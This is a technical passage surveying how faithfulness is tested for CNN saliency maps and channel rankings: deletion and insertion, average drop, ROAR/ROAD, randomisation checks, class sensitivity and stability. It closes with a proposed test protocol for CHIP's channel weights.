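$$\mathrm{del} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f_c\big(x\odot(1-M_k) + x_0\odot M_k\big), \qquad \mathrm{ins} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f_c\big(x\odot M_k + x_0\odot(1-M_k)\big)$$

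Here *x* is the picture, *x*<sub>0</sub> the replacement, *N* the number of pixels and *M<sub>k</sub>* a mask that is 1 for the top *k* pixels. Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better. Neither score determines the other, because insertion uses pictures that keep the top pixels and deletion uses pictures that keep the rest. Insertion is closer to a test of whether the marked pixels are sufficient, and deletion is closer to a test of whether they are necessary. Both scores depend on the replacement value, as the black patches in the breast MRI study showed.

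Applying the deletion test to a heatmap made from channels requires further assumptions. VGG16's last convolutional layer has 14 by 14 positions, so the heatmap contains 196 numbers, but the test has to rank 50,176 pixels. Interpolation orders the 256 pixels in each cell, though nothing in the network justifies that order. The test also assumes that a cell's evidence lies in the pixels directly beneath it, although a single value in this layer can depend on an area of up to 196 by 196 pixels, most of the picture. A poor deletion score could therefore mean that the channel weights are wrong, or only that the evidence lies elsewhere in that area.

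*Metric-Guided Synthesis for Class Activation Mapping* (Luque-Cerpa, Polgreen and colleagues, 2025) blurs whole cells at a time, which avoids ranking pixels within a cell. It still assumes that the evidence lies beneath the cell.

Coarse maps are least reliable for small objects. An object that fills a share ρ of the picture covers ρ*HW* cells of an *H* by *W* layer. In the brain scans Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues used, pituitary tumours filled 1.41% of the picture on average, or 0.9 of a cell in an 8 by 8 layer. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, put its highest point inside the tumour in only 0.7% of these scans. The researchers estimate that an object has to cover about four cells, two by two, before the highest point can reliably fall inside it.

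### Average drop and the fake map

Average drop needs only one extra run per picture. If *y<sub>i</sub>* is the class probability for picture *i* and *o<sub>i</sub>* is the probability after multiplying the picture by its heatmap, then

$$\text{average drop} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\max(0,\ y_i - o_i)}{y_i}$$

Poppi and colleagues demonstrated its main weakness with Fake-CAM, a heatmap that is the same for every picture. It is 1 everywhere except in the top-left corner, where it is 0. Multiplying a picture by it changes almost nothing, so the probability hardly drops. The table shows their results for VGG16 on the ImageNet validation photographs, in per cent.

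| Heatmap | Average drop (lower is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 32.87 | 35.70 |
| Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 11.12 | 19.56 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 32.88 | 8.82 | 36.60 |
| Score-CAM | 26.13 | 9.52 | 47.00 |

Fake-CAM's map is useless, yet it gets a nearly perfect score on average drop. It scores poorly on deletion, but well above Grad-CAM on insertion. Almost all of its pixels are tied, so their order is arbitrary and the map can serve as a rough control for insertion. Grad-CAM scored below that control here but above it on ResNet-50, with 48.5 against Fake-CAM's 38.7.

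Poppi and colleagues propose combining average drop with two other measures, one of which penalises large maps. Fake-CAM scores 0.01 out of 100 on the combined measure. The penalty is reasonable for photographs of single objects, but it would also lower the score of a faithful map if the network used the whole scene.

### Retraining after removal

All these pixel tests use pictures unlike the training data. ROAR ("remove and retrain") addresses this by removing the top-ranked pixels from the training and test pictures and training a new network on the altered pictures. If the new network is still accurate, the removed pixels were apparently not needed. Poolpol and colleagues report that Hooker and colleagues introduced this benchmark in 2019 and found that several methods performed close to random rankings.

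But the new network can learn to use different evidence. Suppose a dog's face and its fur are each enough to identify the breed, and the original network used only the face. A heatmap highlighting the face would be faithful. But a new network retrained on images without faces would use the fur and stay accurate, so the heatmap would score badly. The shape of the removed area can also reveal the class, since a dog-shaped hole is good evidence of a dog.

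ROAD ("remove and debias") is ROAR's successor. It fills each removed pixel with an estimate based on its neighbours, plus a little noise, which makes the removed pixels harder to recognise. It keeps the original network, which takes much less computation than retraining.

Retraining is an even worse test of a channel ranking. When Meyes and colleagues pruned filters from VGG-19, brief retraining repaired most of the damage, so hardly any of the removed filters would have mattered by ROAR's standard.

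### Randomising the network

Adebayo and colleagues proposed another kind of test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). The test is to replace the trained weights with random ones, usually starting at the output and working backwards, and redraw the heatmap. If the heatmap hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the replaced layers had learned.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues applied this test, along with the deletion and insertion tests, to ten CAM methods on brain scans. Their own method, SVD-Fusion CAM, weights each position in a channel separately and keeps only the dominant patterns in the gradients. A second version also merges the maps of a coarse layer and a finer one. HiResCAM, the strongest existing method in their tests, multiplies each activation by its own gradient. The table's last column gives the rank correlation between heatmaps before and after randomising the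 classifier, the network's final part.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Correlation after randomising (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVD-Fusion CAM, two layers | 0.510 | 0.847 | 0.280 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, one layer | 0.453 | 0.845 | 0.307 |
| HiResCAM | 0.442 | 0.840 | 0.265 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.465 | 0.823 | 0.330 |
| LayerCAM | 0.492 | 0.806 | 0.920 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.556 | 0.706 | 1.000 |

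Eigen-CAM uses only the channels' activations, so randomising the classifier cannot affect it. LayerCAM's maps hardly depended on the classifier either, which is more surprising because they found tumours well, with the best pointing-game score of the existing methods. But the test does not separate the better methods. When Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues randomised deeper layers too, most of the gradient-based methods differed by less than the variation between random draws.

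Passing the parameter-randomisation test proves little, since a heatmap of random numbers would also pass. For a channel method, a failure can also be ambiguous. If every channel is active on the tumour, any positive channel weights produce a map of the tumour, so the map can stay the same while the channel weights change completely. A test of the channel ranking should therefore compare the channel weights directly. For CHIP, this would mean randomising VGG16's fully connected layers, running the gated networks again and refitting the regression.

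### Why deletion and insertion disagreed

The two-layer version of SVD-Fusion CAM had the best insertion score on the brain scans but a worse deletion score than Grad-CAM. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues attribute the worse deletion score to the fine structure of its maps, since removing scattered pixels damages an image less coherently than removing one solid blob. They also argue that deletion is least trustworthy on scans, because replacing tissue produces an image especially far from the training data. On VOC photographs, the same version's deletion score was 0.349, slightly better than Grad-CAM's 0.361.

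Their explanation fits both results, but they did not test it directly. One could remove random single pixels from some scans and random solid blocks from others to see how much the shape of the removed area matters.

Redundant evidence could produce the same pattern. For gliomas, one of the tumour types, the researchers suspect that the classifier also uses changes in the surrounding tissue. If so, a sharp map of the tumour would do well at insertion, because the tumour alone is enough for the classification, but badly at deletion, because the evidence in the surrounding tissue remains. Deletion guided by a blurrier map would remove both the tumour and the surrounding evidence early.

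### Can the explanation tell two classes apart?

A heatmap can depend on the trained weights and still look the same for every class. *CASE* tests for this by drawing heatmaps for a network's two most probable classes and comparing the top 5% of pixels in each. A method passes if the median overlap is significantly below 50%. This threshold is lenient, because two random selections would share only about 5%.

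On ImageNet, Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM passed on DenseNet but failed on ConvNeXt, ResNet and VGG. Score-CAM failed only on VGG. The DenseNet result depended on the layer, as Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM both failed when applied to the final normalisation layer instead of the last convolution.

Heatmaps for two classes can overlap heavily without being wrong. The two most probable classes for a photograph may both be terriers, and the evidence for each may be in the same place but in different channels. Unlike a heatmap, a channel ranking can show that difference. The corresponding test for a ranking is to close the top channels for one terrier and check whether its probability falls more than the other's.

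Class information can account for much of a method's faithfulness score. On breast MRI scans, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each method's heatmaps over all classes and repeated the deletion test. Grad-CAM's score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 for a random deletion order. The averaged version of Grad-CAM also used absolute gradients, so losing class information may not explain the whole change.

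*CASE* also introduces a heatmap method of the same name, which removes what the class has in common with its rivals. With γ for the gradient of the class score and γ̄ for the average gradient of the three classes the network most often confuses with it, the method uses

$$\gamma^{\perp} = \gamma - \frac{\gamma\cdot\bar\gamma}{\lVert\bar\gamma\rVert^2}\,\bar\gamma$$

If γ is (3, 1) over two channels and γ̄ is (2, 0), the result is (0, 1). The first channel gets no weight, although it has the larger effect on the class score. This weighting helps explain why the network predicted one terrier class over another, but it doesn't show everything that supports the prediction. The method passed the overlap test on all four networks. On VGG, however, removing the pixels it ranked highest lowered the network's confidence by 13.2 percentage points, less than the 14.7 for Score-CAM and 15.4 for LayerCAM.

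### Stability

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, call an explanation fragile if a change too small to notice can alter it substantially while the predicted label stays the same. They search for such a change δ by solving

$$\max_{\delta}\ D\big(E(x),\,E(x+\delta)\big) \quad\text{with } |\delta_j|\le\epsilon \text{ for every pixel and the same predicted label}$$

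*E* is the explanation and *D* measures how different two explanations are, for example by counting the top pixels they no longer share. In tests on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, the attacks could greatly change the heatmaps from plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes credit backward relative to a reference picture.

A small change in channel values can shift all of the gradient's credit from one channel to another while barely changing the Shapley values. Suppose the score is the larger of two channel values, *a* = 1.00 and *b* = 0.99. The gradient assigns all the credit to *a*. If *a* falls to 0.99 and *b* rises to 1.00, the score is still 1.00, but the gradient now assigns all the credit to *b*. The Shapley values for *a* and *b* change only from 0.505 and 0.495 to 0.495 and 0.505.

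CHIP's weights are fixed once the regression is finished, so a small change to a photograph cannot affect them. This stability is not evidence of faithfulness, since random weights would be just as stable. The relevant test for CHIP is to refit the weights with new gate settings or different photographs and check whether they stay the same. LIME is unstable under a narrow kernel, and CHIP uses a kernel of the same form, which is a reason to run this test.

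Stability across training runs is harder to test, and there is little evidence on it. *CASE* reports results for DenseNet-201 trained on CIFAR-100 with five random seeds. The methods ranked in the same order by class overlap for every seed, but that result concerns heatmaps, not channel weights. Channel weights from two training runs cannot be compared by channel number, because channel 212 in one network has no relation to channel 212 in another. One could match channels by how similarly they respond to the same photographs, but it would be simpler to compare how many channels one has to close to halve a class's accuracy.

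### Optimising the test

Opti-CAM's excellent average drop says little about its faithfulness, because its search maximises nearly the same quantity. Other methods optimise deletion and insertion themselves.

Luque-Cerpa and colleagues search for the formula that turns a network's gradients, Score-CAM weights and Ablation-CAM weights into the channel weights that score best on a chosen metric. On ten ImageNet classes with VGG16, the best formula for deletion was the sum of all three, which scored 0.188 against 0.184 for Ablation-CAM on a version of the metric where higher is better. For insertion, the search returned Score-CAM itself. With a ResNet50 trained on X-rays, the best formula for one measure of overlap with the outlines of infected lung tissue was twice the fifth power of the gradient weights.

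These gains are small, and Luque-Cerpa and colleagues don't describe a separate set of images for testing the winning formulas. More importantly, VGG16 uses its channels the same way whether an evaluator measures deletion or insertion, so if the best weights change with the metric, they can't simply be the channels' importance to the network.

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, trained a second network to draw heatmaps that score well on both the insertion and deletion curves. For each training picture, their method, Ra-NEM, picks a random number *k*, keeps the top *k* pixels of the heatmap and adjusts the second network to raise the class probability. Averaged over four classifiers, Ra-NEM's insertion score minus its deletion score was 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE, but it ranked only fifth on VGG16.

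Møller and colleagues give several arguments for optimising the curves. Researchers already regard them as important measures of whether a heatmap captures how a model works. Ra-NEM trains with three kinds of replacement (black, blurred and random) and with random values of *k*, so it can't adapt to a single version of the test. Its heatmaps changed less under slight noise than those of the other methods, and randomising the classifier changed them almost completely. Finally, a common aim is to find a small region that keeps the score high, and Møller and colleagues see the curves as generalising this aim to regions of every size.

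The last argument is a good one, because a method for finding which pixels keep the class probability high should optimise exactly that. Training with several replacements also helps, and in a check on ConvNeXt, Ra-NEM beat RISE and integrated gradients with all three replacements. But Ra-NEM's high scores are not independent evidence that the classifier relied on those pixels in the original picture. Khakzar and colleagues showed that a reduced network can preserve an output through previously inactive units, and the same could happen with reduced pictures.

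Schinagl and colleagues optimise the same curves for vision transformers and acknowledge that these are only proxies for the quality of an explanation. They train their method on grid regions of varying size to keep it from exploiting single pixels. Its deletion score was slightly better than that of TIS, a method that removes groups of patches (0.138 against 0.142), but its average drop, which the training does not target, was worse (15.9% against 11.2%). Their heatmaps follow object outlines closely, but the network that draws them is built on DINOv3, a separate vision model, so the outlines may come from DINOv3 instead of the classifier.

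Tests of channel rankings can also be circular. Zhou, Sun and colleagues removed whichever channel's removal most reduced a class's accuracy, so the deletion curve had to be steep on the photographs they used. New photographs would reveal overfitting, but the ranking and the test would still use the same definition of importance. An insertion curve or a different replacement value provides a more independent check.

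### A protocol for per-class channel weights

For weights like CHIP's, a reasonable set of tests would be:

1. Before fitting, set aside photographs from every class and a collection of gate settings.
2. Predict the scores of the held-out runs, separately for each number of closed gates. Compare the predictions with those of a surrogate that gives every channel the same contribution.
3. Draw channel deletion and insertion curves on the held-out photographs, with random orders and a ranking by activation as controls. Rank the channels by contribution as well as by weight, since the weights depend on each channel's scale.
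4. Close one class's top channels on photographs of other classes, including similar ones, and compare the damage.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with a different replacement value.
6. Refit with new gate settings, with each half of the photographs, and with other values of σ and λ. The ranking should stay much the same. Refit again after randomising the classifier, when it should change.
7. Test the heatmaps last, removing whole cells instead of interpolated pixels. Use random orders and a blob in the centre of the picture as controls.

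Researchers have run parts of this procedure for other methods. Shah and colleagues ran a version of step 2 on single images for COAR, and tried a second kind of ablation. For Neuron Shapley, Ghorbani and Zou removed the top filters and tested the network on held-out photographs, with random removal as a control. They also checked that removing one class's filters left overall accuracy intact, which covers part of step 4. Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared ranked removal with random removal for each class, but do not mention using separate photographs. Wang, Su and colleagues switched off the channels on their critical paths, but had no random control.

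Steps 2 to 6 are still missing for CHIP, and its localisation experiment does not replace step 7. Most of these tests would need little computation compared with the original fit. Computing a 20-point deletion curve for each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs takes a million runs through VGG16's last layers, about 1% of the number used to learn CHIP's weights.
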